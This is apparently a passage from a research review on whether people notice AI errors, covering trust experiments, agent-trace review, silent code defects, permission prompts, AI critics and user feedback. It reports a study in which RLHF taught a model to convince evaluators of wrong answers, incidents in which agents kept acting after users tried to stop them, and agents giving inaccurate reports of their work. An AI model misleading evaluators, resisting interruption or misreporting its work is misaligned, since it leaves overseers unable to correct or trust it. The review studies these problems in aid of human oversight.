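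If style and explanation can hide errors, training a model to please its readers might make its errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They hired evaluators from universities and from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, to judge answers to questions about long stories and solutions to programming problems. Evaluators had a time limit for each item, typically three to ten minutes. To measure how often evaluators accepted wrong answers, the team used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so that a change in which questions it got wrong could not affect the result. They reported that training made the model better at convincing the evaluators but not better at the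 tasks.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, did not see the stories at all. Under those conditions, the model being trained could learn only to sound right. When they supplied the stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did this for only one of the original set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

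In a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with an earlier version of their critique, Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in popular training software. They said they had also withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces misleading answers to the extent Wen's team reported, but it does not change the finding that human evaluators accepted fluent wrong answers. Withholding the stories also fairly imitates a user who asks a chatbot about a report they have not read, since that user also judges an argument without its source.

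### Would people check if it mattered?

Participants in these experiments had little reason to care whether a cartoon turtle was green. Marcoccia and colleagues paid a base fee of £0.30, and without a bonus, participants lost no money by answering carelessly. Someone deciding about a medicine or a mortgage might read far more carefully. If so, the low rates would reflect participants' boredom and be weak evidence of how often users notice errors.

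Marcoccia and colleagues anticipated this objection and tied money to each answer in three of their experiments. People gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and kept what they had if they declined to answer. In the first, the researchers explained the payments only once, and money had no reliable effect on how often people declined. In the next, with 843 people, they repeated the rule beside every question. Among people who could consult the AI, the share of questions answered correctly rose from 11% to 16%, and the share they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8%. People without the AI, with the same payments, got 27% right and declined 41%.

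At those rates, people with access to the AI would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions, and people without it about three cents. Declining every question would have cost nothing. Carelessness cannot fully explain why people with the AI kept answering, because they consulted it less often when money was involved, so they had noticed the payments. More likely, they believed the answers. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, while only 17% of their answers were correct.

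Financial stakes did lead some people to reject advice they had seen, which supports part of the objection. When everyone was shown the advice automatically, stakes raised the share of right answers from 7% to 14%. That was still about half the accuracy of people who saw no advice.

Telling people how they had done had larger effects. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, where students earned no money for accuracy, those who learned the right answer after each question became wary of an assistant that was always wrong. It persuaded only 21% of them to abandon the right answer they were most sure of, compared with 48% of those who got no feedback. Shaw and Nave both paid people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and told them immediately whether they were right. Rejection of faulty advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%, as the earlier table shows.

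That is the best result among Shaw and Nave's conditions, but it is less encouraging than it looks. The bonus and feedback also made people better at the problems when they had no chatbot, from 42.4% to 64.2% right. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. So the gap between working alone and working beside a faulty chatbot grew from about 12 percentage points to about 19. People tried harder and solved more problems, but bad advice still cost them at least as much as before. (The figures for working alone come from a single question per person, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.)

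Feedback is also the remedy users are least likely to have. Someone who is told the right answer after every question does not need to notice errors unaided. Jones and colleagues note that people mostly ask chatbots about things they do not know, and that the consequences of bad financial or career advice may arrive late and have several possible causes.

The objection is stronger when it comes to outside sources, because high stakes give people a reason to look things up and these experiments mostly kept them from doing so. Jones and colleagues excluded students who admitted using outside sources, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched elsewhere. The rates are therefore best read as how often people notice errors from the answer alone. A careful user who decides to use a search engine could find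 many more false facts.

People usually decide to check information because they doubt it. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an example at once to see which ones affect people's choices. Participants were more likely to verify information when they were already sceptical of it and less likely when it came from highly credible sources. Cues that encouraged verification did not make it more likely. Relying on doubt works poorly for the errors that most need checking, because an error that sounds right raises no doubt.

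Liao and Sundar tried to prompt checking directly. Some people saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had an optional button for checking it, some had to press the button before they could continue, and some had none of these. The icon alone did not lower trust. People who pressed a button rated the false information as less credible, and according to McVerry, nearly half of the participants checked when they had the option. It is hard to know how much of the optional button's effect came from checking, because the people who pressed it may already have had doubts. A compulsory check avoids that problem, but it would interrupt users on every correct answer.

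### Can people catch most errors?

It is reasonable to claim that users notice most errors in which the assistant did something other than what they wanted, as long as they can see what it did. The evidence is against that claim for plausible errors of fact or reasoning. Without feedback, people rejected a majority of wrong answers only when they were already almost certain of the right one, and even then the majority was small once the assistant gave arguments for its answer.

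Whether users catch most errors depends on how common each kind is. Suppose, for illustration, that people catch every mismatch and 20% of all other errors. Mismatches would then have to make up at least 37.5% of errors for people to catch half of the total. If people caught only 80% of mismatches, the required share would be 50%. People might easily catch most errors from a writing assistant whose typical mistake is the wrong tone, but probably not from a chatbot they use mainly to learn unfamiliar facts.

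The rates could also change as assistants improve. The experimental assistants were wrong far more often than a good chatbot is, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" answers as much. Jones and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that rare errors will be harder to catch, because a user who has checked an assistant several times and found it right may be less likely to notice when the next answer is wrong. In their first experiment, students accepted a false answer in 96% of cases after seeing the assistant proved right four times, although this covers only 24 students, all of whom had felt unsure. In the third experiment, the assistant talked 67% of students with that experience out of the right answer they felt surest of, compared with 38% when it had been just as accurate but nobody had confirmed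 it.

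## Checking the work of agents, and help from AI critics

Most answers in those experiments fit on one screen. An agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, can give the user far more to check. It may open thirty web pages or rewrite a dozen files before the user looks at anything. The user then sees the result, a short summary and perhaps a trace, a log of the steps that often includes screenshots.

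An agent has more chances to make errors in a longer run. If each step were right 99% of the time and nothing repaired a bad one, only about 60% of 50-step runs would be free of errors. Later steps also build on earlier ones. An agent that books a museum visit for the wrong date may then book the train and hotel for that date too. A user who notices at the end has to fix three bookings, and can't get the money back for the train if the ticket is non-refundable.

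*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents failed their users. In 54 of 60 incidents, users regained control only after the important actions had begun or finished. In 17 of 42, the agent carried on after users tried to stop it. The collection includes only incidents in which something went wrong, so these proportions do not describe ordinary use. In one case, an agent at the app-building service Lovable wrote an access check backwards, so it let in the people it should have kept out. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

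### What people find in a trace

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users who want to know what an agent did can trust its own report, which may be inaccurate, or go through the trace themselves. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined how well people review traces. They ran three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its steps as text and screenshots.

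In the first study, people supervised the agent as it worked and could edit its plan, type instructions or take over the browser. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed this, but none of them got the right figure. Two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. They asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to satisfy both requests.

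The second study compared three hand-made summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the result was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. Each design came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. But people who accepted a wrong result often said that the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process, which can look right even when the agent copies the wrong price from the right page.

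For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the trace and compared this new view with the ordinary one. Each person judged four results with each view, and half of the results were wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary view and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each view, so the whole gain came from the correct results. People wrongly marked two correct results as wrong with the ordinary view and none with the new one.

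With the new view, people who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271. The view also made people more confident when they missed an error, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. This may be because the checklist followed the agent's own account of the run, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it.

### Code that passes its tests

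Users can at least check a program by running it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to build six short functions with a coding agent. They controlled the agent's first versions so that two functions were correct, two failed a set of automatic checks, and two had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants' work had to pass the checks before they handed it in, but the instructions said that the checks covered only basic functionality.

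Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. One task was to total a member's charges, and the defective version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues tracked how far participants got with each silent defect. Between the two rounds, participants saw the results for their first three functions.

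| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested something the requirements put at risk | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through these stages.) Almost everyone did some extra checking, so laziness doesn't explain the misses well. The most common failure was checking the wrong thing. In 23 tasks, people only reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code in general terms. Those who recognised a defect usually fixed it (26 of 30 cases), a far better rate than the aquarium group's. But the functions were short and participants could edit the code themselves, so the figure does not isolate the effect of typed corrections.

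Seeing the results after the first round seems to have helped. The share of defects fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may account for some of the rise. People's confidence was no guide to whether they had found the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

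Programming skill mattered a good deal, but experience with agents made no measurable difference. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. Even the beginners could write simple scripts. Someone who uses an agent because they cannot program at all has fewer ways to find such a defect, but they can still test the program by using it. A club treasurer who has never seen Python could enter a charge and a refund and check the result, if they thought to do so.

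A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a function that had failed its checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Approving and interrupting

Some actions cannot be undone, so many agents ask the user for permission before they act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of such prompts with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

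Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing most permission prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low figure. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not damage anything of theirs. Still, the decline over a session fits the idea that people stop reading prompts that are nearly always harmless.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This is little evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. Plans better match what users know, since they can see whether a plan is what they wanted, and plans presumably come up less often than commands. Some of those rejections will be changes of mind rather than corrections of an error. Approving a plan also can't prevent mistakes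 in carrying it out, which were the kind people overlooked when the process seemed reasonable.

Users can also interrupt an agent without being asked. According to Blockchain News, an Anthropic study of Claude Code in early 2026 found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any approvals in more than 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. As they gain experience, users seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints part of Anthropic's text, cautions that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may only be users adjusting the settings to their taste.

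Experienced users' higher interruption rate doesn't show that they catch more errors, because someone who approves every step can object by refusing one and has less need to interrupt. The rate also doesn't measure how many errors passed without an interruption. A fall in interventions is just as hard to interpret. *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (gu-log, 2026) reports that interventions among Anthropic's own staff dropped from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People may have stepped in less because there was less to correct, because they had stopped looking, or both.

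People sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than a wrong answer. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people stepping in when an agent repeated a useless action or ignored a condition such as "under $100". Others took over before the agent could make a mistake they couldn't reverse. In several of these situations, people took the next steps themselves, which is closer to a direct edit than to a correction in words.

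### More changes than reviewers can read

Software companies have long had developers submit proposed code changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this process at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

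By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had about doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed near 50%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% to 84%.

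These shares understate the change because the volume of pull requests grew so much. Roughly nine times as many pull requests now received no human review. The number with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load mostly by approving more of them without comment. Reviewers appear to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review.

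It is less clear that this did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. Reviewers who approved a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The company's conditions were unusually favourable to AI, with no limits on developers' use of the tools, so its figures may not apply to other companies.

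### A second model as critic

If people have too little time or knowledge to find the faults in a model's output, a second model can act as a critic. It receives the task and the output and lists suspected faults. The person then checks each one, discards those that seem mistaken, and adds any others they find. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues showed people critiques alongside summaries of texts, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) reports that this helped them find about 50% more flaws than they found unaided. At that rate, someone who found 20 flaws alone would find 30 with critiques.

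A controlled experiment on code review had much less favourable results. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted faults. Each wrote some reviews from scratch and started others from a review by ChatGPT. The median share of planted faults found was 50% in both conditions, although ChatGPT's reviews had already pointed out 42% on average. If the developers had searched equally well in both conditions and added ChatGPT's finds to their own, they should have reached about 70%, assuming the two sets of finds were unrelated. Instead, they concentrated on the lines ChatGPT had commented on and found little else. With ChatGPT's review, they reported more problems in total, but mostly minor ones, and saved no time.

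In a third condition, the developers began with a review that listed every planted fault. They kept nearly all of it and usually reported 100% of the faults. So people with a critic may find roughly what the critic finds, which means a critic has to be good to be much better than none. The paper recommends that reviewers inspect the code themselves before reading the automated review. This would keep their own search independent but take more time.

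That experiment used an old version of ChatGPT, though *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the result as a reason not to trust AI reviews too much. Newer critics can find more errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. Omissions are hard for people to notice too, because there is no text to question, so a critic may be least useful for the errors that people also tend to miss.

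Litvak did not count how often the systems objected to something that was right, but two other studies give some idea. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Of the points that only the AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct, so nearly one in five was not. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that only about 40% of the extra problems ChatGPT raised in code were meaningful. Some of the rest may have been true but trivial, and these still take time to read. Both studies used work with plenty to criticise. If an output were nearly all correct, a larger share of a critic's objections would probably be false, as would a larger share of a user's, for the same reason.

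### Telling a good critique from a bad one

An AI critique can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and even experts miss many of these errors. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in some of an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos and had experts check the verdicts. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct verdicts.

As a rough illustration, suppose people were equally good at judging the AI reviewers' points on scientific papers. Out of 100 points, 82 would be right and 18 wrong. People would discard about eight of the wrong points and eight of the right ones. The share of wrong points would fall from 18% to about 12%, but about half of the discarded points would have been right.

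Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with people who lacked expertise, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 and knew that it was right most but not all of the time. When asked directly, the model correctly answered three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

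On their own, participants got 55% of the questions right. After talking to the model, those who had read both arguments got 73% right and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have got 75% right by accepting the model's direct answer each time. So non-experts who read a good argument and a bad one did no better than if they had ignored both and trusted the model.

The arguments did help when the model's direct answer was wrong. People who read them moved less towards the model's answer in general, which protected them from its errors but also made them doubt more of its right answers. Whether the arguments help overall depends on how often the model is wrong, which was one time in four here.

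Participants questioned the model and reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where its direct answer was wrong. In 20 of those, the model gave the right answer outright during the conversation. In 40, or about a fifth of the 192, people drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. In a second experiment, participants checked long answers from GPT-4 by searching the web, some of them with research guidance from the model. Participants with and without this guidance became more confident in the answers after their research, including the answers that were wrong.

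## What users say when a chatbot gets something wrong

In most of those experiments, researchers asked people to judge answers. Users in ordinary chats often comment on an answer in their next message without being asked. These comments, known as naturally occurring feedback, show how people word corrections outside an experiment.

### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) sorted these remarks into five forms in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. To see how common each form is, a member of the team went through the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with 25 language models. The team excluded offensive and non-English conversations, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all.

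The invented examples below assume that a user wants a soup recipe scaled up for ten people and the chatbot gives quantities for six.

| Form | Invented example | Cases | What a system can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "Rewrite the recipe so that it feeds ten people." | 37 | Compare the two requests and try again |
| Saying it is wrong, with a correction | "No, that's enough for six. I need ten portions." | 18 | Change the quantities and leave the rest alone |
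| Saying it is wrong, without a correction | "That's not right." | 13 | Search for the error or ask what it is |
| Asking for clarification | "How many litres of stock is that?" | 24 | Supply the missing detail |
| Praise | "Perfect, thanks!" | 9 | Keep the answer |

Users reliably name the error or the remedy only in the second form, which appeared in at most 8% of the 223 conversations. Rephrasing was twice as common. A rephrased request can contain the same information, but the user writes as if the conversation were starting again, so the system has to work out what the first answer missed. Developers can also use these remarks in training. For instance, if a rephrased request gets a better answer than the original did, the two answers can serve as a good and a bad example.

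The forms of feedback overlap. In their instructions for an automatic labeller, Don-Yehiya and colleagues illustrated rephrasing with "Actually, I wanted..." and correction with "No. I wanted you to...". When a second person labelled some of the conversations, the two labellers agreed fairly well on whether a message contained feedback, with a kappa of 0.65 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Where both saw feedback, they chose the same form 79% of the time.

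Users' corrections can be terse. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects messages that students sent to ChatGPT. One student wrote "no i mean without using boolean". Another wrote "i mean keep the whole essay" and asked for about 300 fewer words. Both were objecting to how ChatGPT had understood the request. But the first student may never have mentioned booleans before, in which case the message added a condition and ChatGPT had made no mistake.

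Praise can be misleading too. A user might write "Perfect, thanks!" about a soup recipe without noticing that it makes the wrong number of portions. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also noticed in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that users tended to praise models for complying with inappropriate requests, sometimes to encourage a model to carry out a harmful task.

### Why the reported rates differ so much

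Estimates of how often users give feedback range from about 18% to 92% of messages. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the user's next message in 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and counted feedback in 165 (92%) of the 179 messages that followed an answer.

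Different definitions explain some of the gap. When Peng and colleagues checked 200 of their messages by hand, about 14% of the neutral ones, or roughly 11% of all the messages, were questions about the previous answer. Counting these as requests for clarification would raise the share with feedback from 18% to nearly 30%. The two teams also interpret such questions differently. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat a request for clarification as mildly negative because the answer left something out. Peng and colleagues treat a related follow-up question as mildly positive because it shows engagement, and the question about litres of stock could count as either.

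Later messages in a conversation are also more likely to contain feedback. In Liu, Zhang and Choi's sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 58% of users' second messages contained feedback, compared with 96% from the fifth message on. One likely reason is that satisfied users leave, so the conversations that continue are often those where something still needs changing. Both rates are also inflated because the team reused conversations in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The team chose its WildChat conversations at random, but almost half of the messages it labelled there came from the fifth position or later.

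Some studies count conversations instead of messages, which gives higher rates. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an automatic method to find feedback in 485 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in WildChat. That fits with Peng and colleagues' finding of feedback in 18% of messages. If every message had an independent 18% chance of containing feedback, 45% of conversations with three follow-up messages would contain feedback.

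Automatic labelling adds its own errors, which can make the total too low or too high. Liu, Zhang and Choi tested GPT-4o-mini against their hand labels and found that it recognised only 36% of the messages with feedback, even with their improved instructions. Of the messages it flagged, 61% contained feedback. So for every 100 real cases, it would find 36 and wrongly add about 23, for a total of 59. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' method found 58 of their 101 cases but flagged 76 other passages, for a total of 134. Peng and colleagues' hand check found no missed complaints among the neutral messages, so missed feedback probably explains little of their low figure.

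None of these counts shows how often users complained about correct answers, because the researchers mostly recorded whether users complained, not whether they were right. Peng and colleagues did notice that users sometimes complained when a model had correctly refused a request, and they corrected about 572 such cases while building a training set of 186,000 examples. They did not check whether complaints about other answers were justified.

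### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

Counting users' reactions does not show whether they helped. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at what happened after users reacted, using 249,834 conversations held between 25 April and 9 May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot website. The Stanford University researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic answered them with Clio, a tool in which a language model labels conversations and groups similar ones. The researchers saw the groups and their totals but not the conversations.

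The researchers found "friction", meaning anything that slowed a user's progress towards a goal, in 49.7% of conversations. This includes much more than wrong answers, such as vague requests and rounds of clarifying questions. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction, the user and the model both contributed, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrongly. The model alone caused the friction in 38.6%, and the user alone in 19.4%. Most of the model's share came from things it could not do. Hallucination, in which a model makes something up, was the source in only 8.3% of conversations with friction, or about 4% of all conversations.

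Shao and colleagues classified the users' responses with a scheme adapted from *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025). In that scheme, a user can *repair* a misunderstanding by correcting it directly ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"), *reformulate* the request in other words, or *restart* the conversation. Users repaired in about half of the conversations with friction, reformulated in 22.3% and restarted in 0.8%. The restart figure is probably too low, because it leaves out people who gave up and opened a new chat.

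Users took some active step to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, but many of these steps, such as pasting in a document that the model could not open or pressing the model to get past a refusal, were not corrections of an error. The passive responses included changing the subject and expressing dissatisfaction without saying what was wrong.

The labelling model also judged whether the friction had been productive, unproductive or mixed. The researchers published these rates for some of the responses:

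| What the user did | Productive | Unproductive |
|---|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% | – |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% | – |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% | – |
| Probed for a misunderstanding, for example with clarifying questions | 67.1% | – |
| Repaired a misunderstanding (all kinds) | 61.8% | – |
| Reworded the request | – | 19.8% |
| Reformulated after removing an image | – | 40.4% |

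Shao and colleagues conclude that rewording a request without changing its substance works less well than the more direct responses. The table supports this only weakly for ordinary rewording, because its two columns measure different things. Ordinary rewording was unproductive in 19.8% of conversations, and the other 80.2% were productive or mixed, in unknown proportions. Challenging the model's reasoning was unproductive in at most 18.5% of conversations, so the difference between the two could be large or very small. The result is clearer for reformulating after removing an image, which was productive in at most 59.6% of conversations.

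### Whether the wording made the difference

A conversation could count as productive without ending in a right answer. The labelling model had to judge whether the friction led to "clarification, refinement, deeper understanding, or improved output". Suppose a user insists that a correct date is wrong, and the chatbot apologises and changes it. The disagreement is settled and the user is satisfied, so the model might well label the friction productive. The 76.8% for factual errors may therefore include some cases where the user was wrong.

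The researchers tested the model's labels on only ten WildChat conversations for each question. At first, the labels matched the researchers' own 56% of the time. The researchers then rewrote the instructions until every label matched, but they used the same ten conversations to do so, so the perfect score does not show how well the model would label new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations would have been weak evidence, because a labeller that is right 74% of the time gets ten out of ten about once in twenty tries. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking any labels on the Claude.ai conversations.

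Users also chose how to respond, and their choice probably depended on the problem. Someone who challenges a chatbot's reasoning has usually noticed something specific to challenge, whereas someone who rewords a request may not know what went wrong. Suppose chatbots fix 90% of simple misunderstandings and 30% of problems that exceed their abilities, whatever the user writes. If simple misunderstandings account for 85% of the challenges and 50% of the reworded requests, and the rest involve problems that exceed the chatbots' abilities, then 81% of the challenges and 60% of the reworded requests will succeed. Challenging would look much more effective even though the wording made no difference. An experiment could separate the effect of the wording from that of the problem by giving users the same wrong answer and randomly assigning them to challenge it or reword their request.

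The researchers had only grouped data, so they could not follow a single conversation to see which message resolved the problem. For example, a user might reword a request twice, challenge the reasoning and then paste in the missing document. Longer conversations leave more room both for friction and for resolving it, and conversations about the most serious tasks averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the least serious. This could partly explain why Shao and colleagues found productive friction concentrated in demanding work such as debugging software and drafting legal documents.

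### The errors nobody mentions

Even with perfect labels, these success rates would not measure how often users notice errors. If 77% of objections succeed, users who object to 800 of 1,000 wrong answers get 616 repaired, while users who object to only 100 get 77 repaired. Poor detection could even raise the success rate, since people who notice only blatant errors may be objecting to the ones that are easiest to fix. A conversation with an unnoticed error may also go smoothly and so look like a success.

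To estimate how many errors users miss, someone has to check every answer, including those that drew no complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite one small sample that people had checked this way, 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019. It contained 48 errors and 11 cases of negative feedback. Even if each case concerned a different error, users reacted to only 23% of the errors.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used language models to look for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. They found failures in 63%. Of the conversations with failures, 79% contained no overt sign from the user of a problem, 12% were visible failures, and 9% were mixed.

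The 79% figure overstates users' silence because most of the conversations ended after a single answer, leaving no later message in which the user could have complained. Among conversations with more than one turn, the share of failures without any sign was 50%. The estimate also depends on how the models classified failures. One of the most common signs they used was a user leaving abruptly, which people also do when they have got what they wanted.

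Potts and Sudhof then gave 2,000 of the single-turn requests to newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most failures were still invisible. The second result is largely a product of the method, because the original users never saw the new answers and so could not object to them.

Written corrections also come disproportionately from active users, who bring harder tasks. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), a language model rated how skilfully users worked with the chatbot in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. It found failures in 64% of the most skilled users' conversations and 24% of the least skilled users'. Of those failures, 59% were visible in the first group and 12% in the second, so about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations contained a visible failure, compared with 3% of the least skilled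 users'. But the comparison is partly circular. The model counted refining an answer as a sign of skill and passively accepting it as a sign of a lack of skill, so users who objected were more likely to get a high rating.

Users may also notice an error without mentioning it. They can fix the text themselves, look up the answer elsewhere or decide that the mistake doesn't matter. In *How people check Claude's work*, Anthropic asked 129 participants in its Claude Academy courses how they judge Claude's answers. They usually compared the answers with something outside the chat, which a chat log may not show. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* found that users checked facts in 5.5% of the conversations in which Claude produced something like a document or an app, and in 9.2% of other conversations. Users refined the result in 94.1% of the first group. Repeated requests for changes can look like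 close checking when users are mostly adjusting the work to their preferences.

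## How a model acts on a correction, right or wrong

When a user objects to an answer, the model should fix what was wrong and leave the rest alone, or change nothing if the user is mistaken. Researchers have mostly measured these two abilities separately. They began with database queries, where they could compare each repair with a known correct answer.

### Repairing a query from one sentence

In the SPLASH task, as Elgohary and colleagues defined it, the model receives the question *q*, the database schema *s* (the tables, their columns and the keys that link them), the wrong parse *p′* and the user's feedback *f*. It has to produce the correct parse *p*. In the "film" example, *f* is the complaint about the address, and *p* is *p′* with `Location_Name` in place of `Address`. A repair counted as successful only if the new query matched the gold query, so a model that fixed two errors out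 of three got no credit.

The team tried several methods on 962 test examples. These are the main results from 2020:

| Method | What it works from | Correction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the parser's second choice | The fact that the first choice was wrong | 11.85% |
| Seq2Struct, retrained with feedback | Question and feedback, but not the wrong parse | 13.72% |
| Hand-written rule that picks from the parser's other candidates | Feedback and wrong parse | 16.63% |
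| EditSQL, retrained with feedback | Question, feedback and wrong parse | 25.16% |

Giving the model the wrong parse helps because a correction usually leaves out whatever was already right. For example, "I want the name of the locations" doesn't mention the filter for "film". EditSQL, then the leading model for querying databases through conversation, could copy that filter from the wrong parse. Even the hand-written rule, which did little more than look for table and column names in the feedback, beat a trained model that wasn't given the wrong parse.

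To check that EditSQL was using the feedback, the team shuffled the corrections so that each query came with one meant for a different query. Accuracy fell to 5.6%, about half of what the parser's second choice achieves with no feedback. The model was therefore using the feedback, and irrelevant corrections made its results worse. It had little chance to learn when to ignore a correction, because SPLASH contains no cases in which a user objects to a correct query.

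### What the 81.5% measures

Elgohary and colleagues compare their best result with an "estimated human accuracy" of 81.5%. They got this figure by reading 200 of the feedback sentences, not by having people repair queries. They judged that 81.5% of the sentences described a complete fix, 13.5% described part of one, and 5% only paraphrased the question. The estimate assumes that a person would succeed whenever the feedback described a complete fix and fail otherwise.

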